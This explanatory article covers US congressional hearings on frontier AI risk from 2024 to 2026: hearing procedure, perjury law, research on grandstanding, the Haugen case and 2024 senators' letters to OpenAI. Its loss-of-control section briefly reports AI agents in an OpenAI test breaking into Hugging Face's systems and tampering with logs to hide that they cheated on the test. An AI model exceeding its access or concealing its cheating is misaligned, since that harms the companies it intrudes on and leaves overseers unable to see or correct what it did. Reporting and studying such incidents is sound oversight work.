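# Congressional oversight hearings on frontier AI risk, 2024 to 2026

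## What a congressional hearing can do

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House of Representatives or the Senate takes testimony from witnesses, usually in public. Committees hold hearings to prepare bills, examine the conduct of agencies and companies, and question presidential nominees. From September 2024 to December 2026, at least nine committees held hearings relevant to the most capable AI systems. The witnesses included former employees of AI companies, chief executives, outside researchers, and parents whose children had come to harm after long exchanges with chatbots. This scrutiny began with a run of Senate hearings in 2023. In *The Future is Here* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted five in the Judiciary Committee alone by late July.

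A hearing does not itself change the law. Whether these hearings changed what Congress did, or mainly what it talked about, depended largely on who had the power to call them, choose the witnesses and act on the testimony.

### Frontier AI, AGI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. No fixed level of ability marks the frontier, so models drop behind it as better ones appear. GPT-5, from the company OpenAI, was a frontier model in September 2025, when the economist Samuel Hammond told a House subcommittee that it could carry out tasks that take human engineers two hours and 17 minutes on average. (The transcript is the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).)

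Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. For example, a single system could replace the accountant, the lawyer and the programmer in one office and do each job about as well as they did. Speakers in Congress use the term loosely. At the same House hearing, the chair, Nancy Mace, spoke of AGI "or the singularity" as if they were one thing, while Hammond paired AGI with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in every domain. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, defined superintelligence in much the same way in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* and added that such systems would be faster and cheaper than people. He said that the leading companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, so that AI systems design and train their successors.

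Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Senators used the Hugging Face incident as their example in 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing them, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to interfere with logs to hide that they had cheated on the test. This attempt brings the case close to the definition, because developers cannot correct behaviour they cannot see.

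### Who calls a hearing, and who speaks

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether and when to hold a hearing and what to title it. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority, cannot schedule one alone. The chair also frames the question. When Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called AI executives to testify in May 2025, the committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. This framing left out the question of whether the barriers were too low.

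Members of the minority party can request hearings and votes. In August 2026, a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, urged the Speaker of the House to arrange open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The chair sets the Senate Banking Committee's agenda, but Democrats on the committee used a hearing in June 2026 to call for a vote on chip export bills, according to their release, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

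Committee staff invite the witnesses. Most can refuse, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did in September 2026, unless the committee issues a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses. Rules in both chambers also entitle the minority to call witnesses, and it often gets one place on a panel of three or four. The House Oversight transcript labels Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution "Minority Witness" and lists two others without a label. Republicans invited three witnesses to a House Judiciary hearing a day later, and all three argued that federal law should override state AI rules, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). A panel is therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion. It can also leave out a whole class of witness. In June 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)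 complained that a hearing on AI security had private and civil-society witnesses but no officials from the federal agencies that work on it.

Mace's hearing of September 17, 2025 followed the usual order. Mace opened it at 2:02 p.m. with a statement, and the ranking member, Shontel Brown of Ohio, then gave hers. The three witnesses stood and swore to tell the truth. Their written statements, which they had already submitted, went into the record in full. Each witness had five minutes to speak, timed by a light that turned green at the start, yellow after four minutes and red after five.

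Members then question the panel in turn, alternating between the parties. House rules give each member five minutes a round, while Senate committees set their own limits, often five or seven minutes. The limit includes both questions and answers. Six members attended Mace's hearing, so a full round could last half an hour, or about ten minutes for each witness. A witness can use up a hostile member's time with long answers, and members can give speeches instead of asking questions. The format makes it hard to press one technical point through several follow-ups until the answer is definite, as trial lawyers routinely do.

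### Oversight hearings and legislative hearings

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into four types. A legislative hearing gathers information on one or more bills before an expected markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. An oversight hearing, in the strict sense, reviews how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing looks into alleged wrongdoing by officials, private individuals or companies, and the committee is more likely to subpoena witnesses and swear them in. A confirmation hearing considers a nominee.

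Hearings about AI companies do not fit this scheme well, because they mostly concern private conduct that may have broken no law. Committees still call them oversight. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee titled its September 2024 hearing with former insiders "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2024). In this everyday sense, an oversight hearing examines conduct or events, while a legislative hearing considers a particular bill.

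The distinction between oversight and legislative hearings has limited practical importance. The Congressional Research Service notes that a committee may hold a legislative hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, and that no rule requires it to draft anything from the testimony or proceed to a markup. Either kind of hearing can therefore supply material for a law or lead to no legislation. The service does regard the decision to hold a hearing as a sign that the subject deserves the committee's time.

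### The legal weight of testimony

Some committees swear in their witnesses and others do not, but an executive who lies to a committee ordinarily faces the same maximum of five years in prison either way. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out the two most relevant federal crimes. Perjury (18 USC 1621) requires an oath, while the general false-statements law (18 USC 1001) applies with or without one.

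Section 1001 has clearly covered Congress only since 1996, when lawmakers extended it to all three branches of government and undid a Supreme Court decision, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 902*. It still applies more narrowly to Congress than to the executive branch. Apart from administrative matters such as payment claims, it covers an "investigation" or "review" that a committee conducts under its authority and its chamber's rules. Testimony at an oversight hearing easily qualifies. A defendant seems to have more room to argue that testimony at a hearing on a pending bill does not, although the Congressional Research Service's summary refers to congressional hearings without making that distinction.

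A prosecutor must also prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew it was false and meant to deceive, and that it was material, meaning capable of influencing the committee, whether or not it did. Much testimony about AI is hard to prosecute under these requirements. An executive's claim that a model passed a certain safety test can be checked, but a prediction of AGI within two years, or a statement that the company's precautions are adequate, is an opinion. The prosecutor would have to show that the speaker did not hold it. Withholding information is even harder to prosecute, because a charge of concealment requires a legal duty to disclose.

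Congress cannot itself charge a witness with lying. After Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, testified in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that he had "demonstrably lied to Congress" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Justice Department decides whether to pursue such an accusation.

Questions for the record, which members send to a witness in writing after the hearing, partly make up for the five-minute limit on questioning. Members can use them to ask for figures and dates that a witness may not know from memory, and committees normally print the answers with the transcript, so others can later compare them with events. Section 1001 covers false writings as well as speech. But lawyers usually help draft the answers, members can't follow up on the spot, and reporters are no longer there. Publication is also uneven. The House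 Oversight transcript lists Brown's written questions to Turner Lee among documents that "may be available upon request". The official record is also slow to appear. The government printer didn't issue the records of two September 2025 hearings, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) and the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), until the following year.

### Committees and party control

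Neither chamber has a standing committee for AI. It falls within the jurisdiction of many committees, meaning the subjects on which each handles bills. In 2025 and 2026, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee treated AI as an industry. The Senate Banking Committee, under Tim Scott of South Carolina, addressed it through chip exports and the economy, which dominated the hearing described in IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Chuck Grassley of Iowa chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose subjects include crime and the courts. In the House, James Comer of Kentucky chaired Oversight, Jim Jordan of Ohio chaired Judiciary, and Andrew Garbarino of New York took over Homeland Security during 2025. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chaired Energy and Commerce, and John Moolenaar of Michigan chaired the select committee on competition with China.

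A chair can stretch a subcommittee's jurisdiction to cover AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* shows that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired its subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Parents testified about chatbots before that subcommittee in September 2025. A year later, Hawley took up rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee whose formal subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

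Elections decide who these chairs are. In 2024 Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, so Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, with Hawley as ranking member. In January 2025 Republicans took the Senate and kept the House, so they chose every chair in Congress for two years. Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026 (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026; CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*).

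The new majority takes over on January 3, 2027, and gains the power to subpoena. Hendrix and Jackson expect it to use that power on technology companies (*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, seniority usually counts most in choosing Senate chairs, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is likely to head Judiciary. AI may also stop being split among several committees, since one senator has proposed a select committee on it (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

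### The main hearings, September 2024 to December 2026

Liu's report lists the September 2026 witnesses. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the June 4 witnesses. The Banking Committee has scheduled another session on Nvidia, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for December 17, 2026.

| Date | Title | Committee | Witnesses |
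|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 17, 2024 | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris |
| May 8, 2025 | Winning the AI Race | Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| June 25, 2025 | Algorithms and Authoritarians | House select committee on China | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall, Thomas Mahnken |
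| Sept 10, 2025 | AI've Got a Plan | Senate Commerce Committee, science subcommittee | Michael Kratsios (White House) |
| Sept 16, 2025 | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots | Senate Judiciary, crime subcommittee | Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a third parent; Robbie Torney, Mitch Prinstein |
| Sept 17, 2025 | Shaping Tomorrow | House Oversight Committee, cybersecurity subcommittee | Kinsey Fabrizio, Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee |
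| Sept 18, 2025 | AI at a Crossroads | House Judiciary Committee, courts and AI subcommittee | David Bray, Kevin Frazier, Adam Thierer and others |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Innovation with Integrity | House Energy and Commerce, oversight subcommittee | Marlynn Wei, John Torous, Jennifer King |
| Dec 17, 2025 | The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape | House Homeland Security, two subcommittees | Logan Graham (Anthropic), Royal Hansen (Google), Michael Coates, Eddy Zervigon |
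| June 4, 2026 | The AI Security Landscape | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole, Jack Cable, Matthew Guariglia |
| June 11, 2026 | AI and the American Dream | Senate Banking Committee | David Feith, Sarah Myers West and others |
| Sept 30, 2026 | Rogue AI | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette |
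| Dec 3, 2026 | Hearing on Nvidia and chip exports | Senate Banking | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |

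## How to judge whether a hearing changed anything

Most bills fail regardless of what witnesses say, so counting new laws would make nearly every hearing look useless. Political scientists have therefore studied earlier effects, such as which problems committees take up and what members learn from witnesses. Their work mostly concerns federal agencies or congressional hearings in general, not AI companies, but it still gives a fair idea of the effects a useful hearing has.

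### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways that Congress supervises the executive branch. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, hoping to catch or deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to notice violations and complain about them, such as access to information and the right to sue. It then acts mainly on complaints. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the executive branch, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that these scholars were looking for police patrols and overlooking fire alarms.

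McCubbins and Schwartz reasoned from members' incentives and did not test the idea on a set of hearings. A committee on patrol spends most of its time on conduct that nobody objects to, and it misses whatever falls outside its sample. An alarm leads the committee to a particular injured person, who does much of the work of finding the problem and will be grateful for help. A Congress that seldom patrols may therefore still be supervising in the way that suits its members best. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) are more critical of these incentives. They write that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, and often respond to alarms in that way.

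Many of the hearings on frontier AI began with an alarm, such as a resignation, a lawsuit or a company's report of an incident. The fire-alarm theory of oversight assumes that people outside an agency can see problems inside it because Congress has passed laws that let them look. But outsiders have no comparable right to inspect an AI company's internal tests, and a contract may forbid insiders to describe them. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and a committee that only waits for alarms will hear about some dangers late.

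### Hearings without a bill

Agenda-setting means changing which problems lawmakers treat as needing action, whether or not a law follows. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that an issue can stay quiet for decades while one committee and the groups around it agree on what it is about. Change comes when someone takes the issue to another committee that defines it differently. Nuclear power, for instance, was a question of cheap energy until other committees began to treat it as a question of safety. According to Washington Monthly's *Low information lawmakers* (2015), they think clear jurisdictions narrow the information a committee considers relevant, while overlapping ones lead to disputes over what is at stake.

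Airline deregulation is the magazine's example. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on how federal regulation kept fares high, although the Judiciary subcommittee he chaired had no authority over airline bills. The Commerce Committee, which did, then took up the matter. A 1978 law ended federal control over fares and routes, and prices fell.

In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995), Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner looked for the same pattern in all committee hearings on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986, and interviewed committee staff. Strict rules determine which committee handles a bill, but chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings that don't consider a bill. Talbert and colleagues expected ambitious chairs to use these nonlegislative hearings to claim new issues and force rival committees to act on matters they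 would rather leave alone. They found that the hearings were particularly important for redefining issues and encroaching on other committees' territory.

All four subjects drew long political conflict, so the study can't show how often a nonlegislative hearing on a less contentious subject changes nothing. It does show that a committee without a bill isn't necessarily idle. In a subcommittee on disaster management, Hawley questioned witnesses about rogue AI agents, as Talbert and colleagues would expect of an ambitious chair.

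### What members do with their time

Members can use their five minutes to seek information from the witness or to make a speech. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* measures grandstanding in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park counts a statement as grandstanding if it praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a policy position on subjective grounds, or asks a question meant to embarrass the witness. Requests for facts or expert opinion fall at the other end of the scale.

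The scoring began with 3,000 paragraphs from members' statements. Online workers, whom Park had first trained and tested, saw two paragraphs at a time and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. They made 30,000 such comparisons. A statistical model then gave each paragraph a strength *a* and each worker a reliability *b*, so that the probability of a worker choosing paragraph *j* over paragraph *i* was

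exp(*b*(*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ)) / (1 + exp(*b*(*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ))).

A worker with a reliability of 1 has a 73% chance of choosing the stronger of two paragraphs whose strengths differ by one point. Park trained a set of machine-learning models on these scores and used them to rate about a million statements from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs not used in training, the models' ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.70. This is good enough for averages over many statements, but not for judging a single one.

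The same member grandstands more in the minority than in the majority. The difference was about 0.6 points when different parties held the House and the White House, and about 1.3 points when one party held both. Those shifts are modest, since a member's average score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. Chairs' statements scored over 4 points lower than those of ordinary members. Park attributes this to members making speeches when they can't pass bills. House Democrats were in this position in 2025 and 2026.

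Speeches also seem to win votes. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, compared House members with themselves across terms and found that each extra point of grandstanding went with a vote share 0.07 percentage points higher at the next election. A typical change of 4.3 points would be worth about 0.3 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race. Legislative effectiveness, a standard score for how far members move their bills, had no detectable effect on votes. Donations from political action committees rose with legislative effectiveness but not with grandstanding. Park calls the findings correlational, because something else that changes in a member's career could affect both speeches and votes.

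Grandstanding also varies with a hearing's purpose. In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) sorted a sample of hearings from the same years by purpose. Hearings about a problem scored about 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than those about a proposed solution, and 1.4 points higher than those about how an existing policy was working. Hearings on science and technology had the lowest average score of any subject. AI hearings may not score as low, since many of them concern problems for which no committee has agreed on a bill.

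### What members can learn

Witnesses give committees different kinds of information. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2022) collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. For a shorter period, they also counted the words in House testimony that tend to accompany analysis. Government officials and think tank researchers used the highest share of these words, and unaffiliated citizens and religious groups used the lowest. But officials used only about 32 more such words than unaffiliated citizens, in testimony that averaged 1,923 words. The count also doesn't measure whether the analysis is right. A parent who describes what a chatbot wrote to a child may use few analytical words and still tell a committee something that no official knew.

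Ban and colleagues found that, among hearings meant to inform legislation, committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies when no bill was attached, and relatively more trade associations, unions and membership groups when one was. Testimony from these membership-based groups helps members of Congress guess who will support the bill. Together with the work on grandstanding, this suggests that hearings about a problem that has no bill yet have better-informed witnesses but also more grandstanding by members.

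Congress has also weakened its own ability to find experts. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that had studied new technologies for committees and helped them choose among competing experts. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the agency most with the other committees, before and after it closed. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% in those two. House leaders cut committee staff at the same time, which probably made the loss harder to repair.

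A panel of experts can still present only one side. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones reported in *Congressional dysfunction* (2016) that members increasingly heard one-sided information and spent less time learning about solutions. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (2020), they broke the trend down by subject, using published summaries to code 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010. They called a hearing "positional" if it gave only one side of a debate and "exploratory" if it gave more than one side or offered neutral analysis. Overall, 69% of the hearings were exploratory and 44% considered a proposed solution.

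Science and technology departed from the general pattern in one respect. The share of its hearings that were exploratory rose by about 2 percentage points with each two-year Congress, but the share about solutions fell by about 4 points, the steepest drop of any subject. The direction of that drop is more believable than its size, because there were only 309 such hearings and a steady fall of 4 points per Congress over 20 Congresses would cover three-quarters of the percentage scale. The coding is also generous, since one dissenting witness is enough to make a panel exploratory. A panel with three witnesses who want federal law to override state AI rules and one who doesn't would qualify.

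### Five tests for a hearing

This research suggests five things to look for after a hearing: new facts, company commitments, bill text, votes and lasting attention.

A new fact is a document, figure or admission that the public did not have before and that somebody can check. The simplest way to find one is to compare the transcript with earlier news coverage, because committees often invite witnesses whose stories newspapers have already reported. Repeating a story to a committee makes it more credible, since a witness who lies there risks prosecution, but it doesn't add a new fact. Fluent analysis and confident forecasts are easy to mistake for evidence.

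A company's commitment counts if it is specific enough to break, such as a promise to publish the results of a named test by a certain date, rather than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Companies can announce measures they had already planned, often just before an executive testifies, so the date of the internal decision matters more than the date of the press release. Outsiders rarely know when that decision was made. Checking later whether the company kept its word is easier and usually more informative.

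To count as evidence that a hearing changed a bill, a provision should address a problem the witnesses described, and lawmakers should have written or changed it after the testimony. Checking this for the AI bills of 2025 and 2026 means comparing drafts from before and after the hearing, because sponsors like to quote moving testimony in support of text their staff finished months earlier. A bill can also influence the hearing, as when a chair invites a witness because the witness already supports the chair's bill.

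Votes are better evidence than bill introductions, because introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort. A markup takes up a committee's time, and a floor vote takes up the time of party leaders, who have many other bills waiting. Even a huge majority in one chamber can be misleading if members know that the other chamber won't act. Counting votes can also understate progress, because leaders sometimes fold an AI bill into a large spending or defense package, and it never gets a separate vote.

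The last test is whether Congress returns to the subject after news coverage fades. Good signs are a second hearing that takes up questions left open by the first, letters requesting answers that witnesses did not provide, or a rival committee seeking jurisdiction over the issue. The number of hearings is a poor measure because members can repeat the same speeches at each one, and new accidents, rather than earlier hearings, may explain their continued attention.

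A hearing that brings its participants publicity but yields no new facts, commitments, bill text or votes is theater. Such a hearing may still help set the agenda if attention to the issue lasts.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a hearing that seems to pass every test may have caused none of the results. Chairs like to hold hearings on issues where action is already under way, so action will often follow a hearing that made no difference. Stronger evidence than timing alone would be a company that changed its plans during the questioning, a draft bill that gained a section afterwards, or a similar problem that got no hearing and no action.

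Dates can also mislead because a hearing can prompt changes before it takes place. A company that expects hard questions next week may change its product today.

There is evidence that oversight hearings change how federal agencies behave, and Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that the effect is sizeable. Agencies have strong reasons to listen because Congress sets their budgets and can rewrite their powers. A private company has less to fear from a committee that cannot pass a bill, so hearings probably affect AI companies less than Feinstein's result suggests.

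### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on October 5, 2021. She had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was its ranking member. The hearing is a useful case for AI because the witness was an insider, the company was large and secretive, and both parties were sympathetic.

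The hearing did only moderately well at producing new facts. The most damaging finding, a slide in which Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, had appeared in the *Journal* three weeks earlier. Haugen explained how ranking posts by the reactions they provoke could lead a teenager from healthy recipes to material about eating disorders, and she said that the teams meant to catch abuse were too small.

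Facebook made its clearest concession on September 27, before Haugen testified, when it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. In December, Instagram launched a feature that reminded users to take a break, a day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the same subcommittee. In September 2024, it announced restricted accounts for teenagers the day before a House committee voted on a children's safety bill. These were real changes, and the timing suggests that pressure from Congress contributed to them, but the company chose the terms and could alter them later.

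The bill was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced in February 2022. It matched Haugen's testimony well, but not fully. It required platforms to act against harms to minors, such as eating disorders and addictive use, and to let young users switch off personalised recommendations. The first version also gave independent researchers access to platform data, as Haugen had urged. But it left out the dedicated regulator she wanted and her proposed change to Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many lawsuits over what users post.

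The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 28 to 0 in July 2022, and the full Senate passed it as part of a package 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved an altered version that September, but House leaders never brought it to the floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced the Senate bill in May 2025. In December a House subcommittee advanced its own version, which dropped the Senate bill's central duty on platforms to prevent harm. At the end of 2025, more than four years after Haugen testified, the bill was still not law.

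On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of several technology companies about the exploitation of children online. Lewallen and colleagues use that hearing as an example of grandstanding. Lindsey Graham told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that he had "blood on [his] hands", and Tom Cotton questioned TikTok's Shou Chew about his citizenship. Attention to the issue lasted, though, and the Senate passed the children's safety bill six months later. The grandstanding evidently did not prevent a vote, although it can't be shown to have helped bring one about.

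Some of this might have happened without Haugen's testimony. Blumenthal and Blackburn were already interested, and had written to Facebook in August 2021, before the first *Journal* article, to ask what its research showed about children's mental health. Platforms were also under pressure to change their settings because of a British code on the design of services for children. The leak probably mattered more than the hearing, since the documents would have reached the press and the authorities even if the subcommittee had never met. But the hearing gave two senators from opposite parties a shared account of the problem and a public reason to write a bill, and it may well have brought that bill forward by months.

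### Publicity as a help and as a substitute

Publicity from a hearing is arguably valuable even when no law follows. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes oversight as a series of actions meant to serve as both symbol and signal. In response to the signal, state attorneys general can open investigations, lawyers can use testimony to decide which documents to demand, and an employee at another company may decide to speak. In October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over harm to young users, which required no vote in Congress. Members who expect to lose a vote this year can also use a hearing to build support for a later one.

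The opposing argument is that hearings earn members credit for showing concern, which relieves them of the need to act. In the Niskanen Center interview *Do congressional committees still make policy?*, the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen reports finding that committees hold fewer legislative hearings than they used to and have replaced policymaking with oversight. He attributes this more to party leaders taking control of lawmaking than to partisanship itself. On this account, committees turn to publicity because they have lost the power to do much else, and the time they spend on it leaves less for assessing whether a proposed rule would work.

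Park's results support part of both arguments. If voters reward speeches and overlook lawmaking, members have little electoral reason to legislate. But the members most inclined to grandstand are in the minority party, and they would pass few bills even if they kept quiet. The complaint that publicity replaces action therefore applies best to a chair who holds repeated hearings on the same danger and has the committee votes for a bill, but never schedules a markup.

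## Asking for written answers: the 2024 letters to OpenAI

Any member of Congress can send a company written questions without a vote, a witness or a chair's permission. In July and August 2024, eight members sent OpenAI a total of three letters asking about its safety research and the contracts it gave departing employees. The first went out eight weeks before the Senate hearing with former insiders.

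### What a letter can compel

Only a full chamber, or a committee, subcommittee or chair acting with its authority, can force anyone to hand over documents, so a letter from individual members is only a request. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), a Justice Department opinion, applies this rule even to ranking members. The opinion concerns requests to federal agencies, and the office had reason to read Congress's powers narrowly because it advises the executive branch. But the opinion relies on a 1978 appeals court ruling that stated the rule in general terms, and it describes cooperation by private persons as voluntary too.

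None of the eight members wrote as a chair. Mark Warner of Virginia chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee but signed simply as a senator, and Chuck Grassley signed as ranking member of the Budget Committee. Because the members were not acting for a committee, a misleading reply to such a letter probably carries less legal risk than misleading testimony. Companies still have reasons to answer, since silence looks bad in the press and a member may soon gain power, as Grassley did when he became chair of the Judiciary Committee five months after he wrote.

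Letters often come before hearings because they take little effort and help staff prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) advises first working out what information exists and who holds it. Sometimes a telephone call is enough to get it, while other disputes over information have gone to the Supreme Court. Written answers help staff decide which documents to demand and which witnesses to invite, and they commit the company to a version of events that a later witness can contradict. An evasive answer can also be useful because it gives a chair grounds for a subpoena.

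A "friendly subpoena" gives legal cover to someone who wants to help a committee but fears breaking a confidentiality rule. It might help a former employee who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but the eight members could not issue one by letter.

### Resignations, exit agreements and a complaint

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with another researcher, Jan Leike.

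Safety staff began leaving OpenAI early in 2024. William Saunders left first, Daniel Kokotajlo followed in April, and the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. On May 17, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved their team of about 25 people (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including another cofounder, John Schulman.

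The same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a nondisparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. OpenAI enforced the agreement through vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Employees who refused to sign would forfeit that equity, and those who signed could lose it later for criticising OpenAI or even for admitting that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known of the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by that, and had never taken back anyone's equity. The company voided the terms before the end of May.

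Kahn's May 21 article also covered the 20% promise. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but it had to give up more ambitious ideas. The six spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their equity. The exit agreements thus made it harder for outsiders to learn whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

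On June 4, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the signers' main reason: ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers the signers feared were not illegal.

Some OpenAI employees found a law that might apply. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, whose rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In a covering letter dated July 1, they alleged four faults in OpenAI's contracts:

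- The ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements themselves were confidential.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI produce every agreement with a nondisclosure clause, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they also gave their letter to Grassley's office, which passed it to reporters. The *Washington Post* published the story on July 13. A day earlier, it had reported that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, launched in May, into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but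 conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams.

### Twelve questions from five senators

Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman on July 22 with three other Democrats (Warner, Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch) and the independent Angus King. Their letter contains 12 questions, with answers due by August 13 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Every footnote cites a news report, an OpenAI page or a White House fact sheet. The senators had no documents of their own, so they asked the company to confirm or deny what the press had reported.

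The senators first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted it to describe the steps it was taking, and if not, to state the actual percentage, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a figure. They also described the commitment more broadly than OpenAI had made it. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it held in July 2023, specifically for work on controlling superintelligence.

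OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31, nearly two weeks early. He said the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. The next day, Altman loosened the promise further by describing a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that wording, filtering harmful chatbot answers could count towards the 20%, although it has little to do with superintelligence.

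In two questions about the exit agreements, the senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement terms, and to remove any other provisions that could penalise critics, such as the power to exclude someone from a tender offer. A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash. An employee excluded from these sales may be unable to sell their equity, even if the company can't cancel it. Kwon promised not to enforce the nondisparagement terms unless they were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

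The senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether the company did the same. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. Kwon described an anonymous hotline and a staff handbook that banned retaliation.

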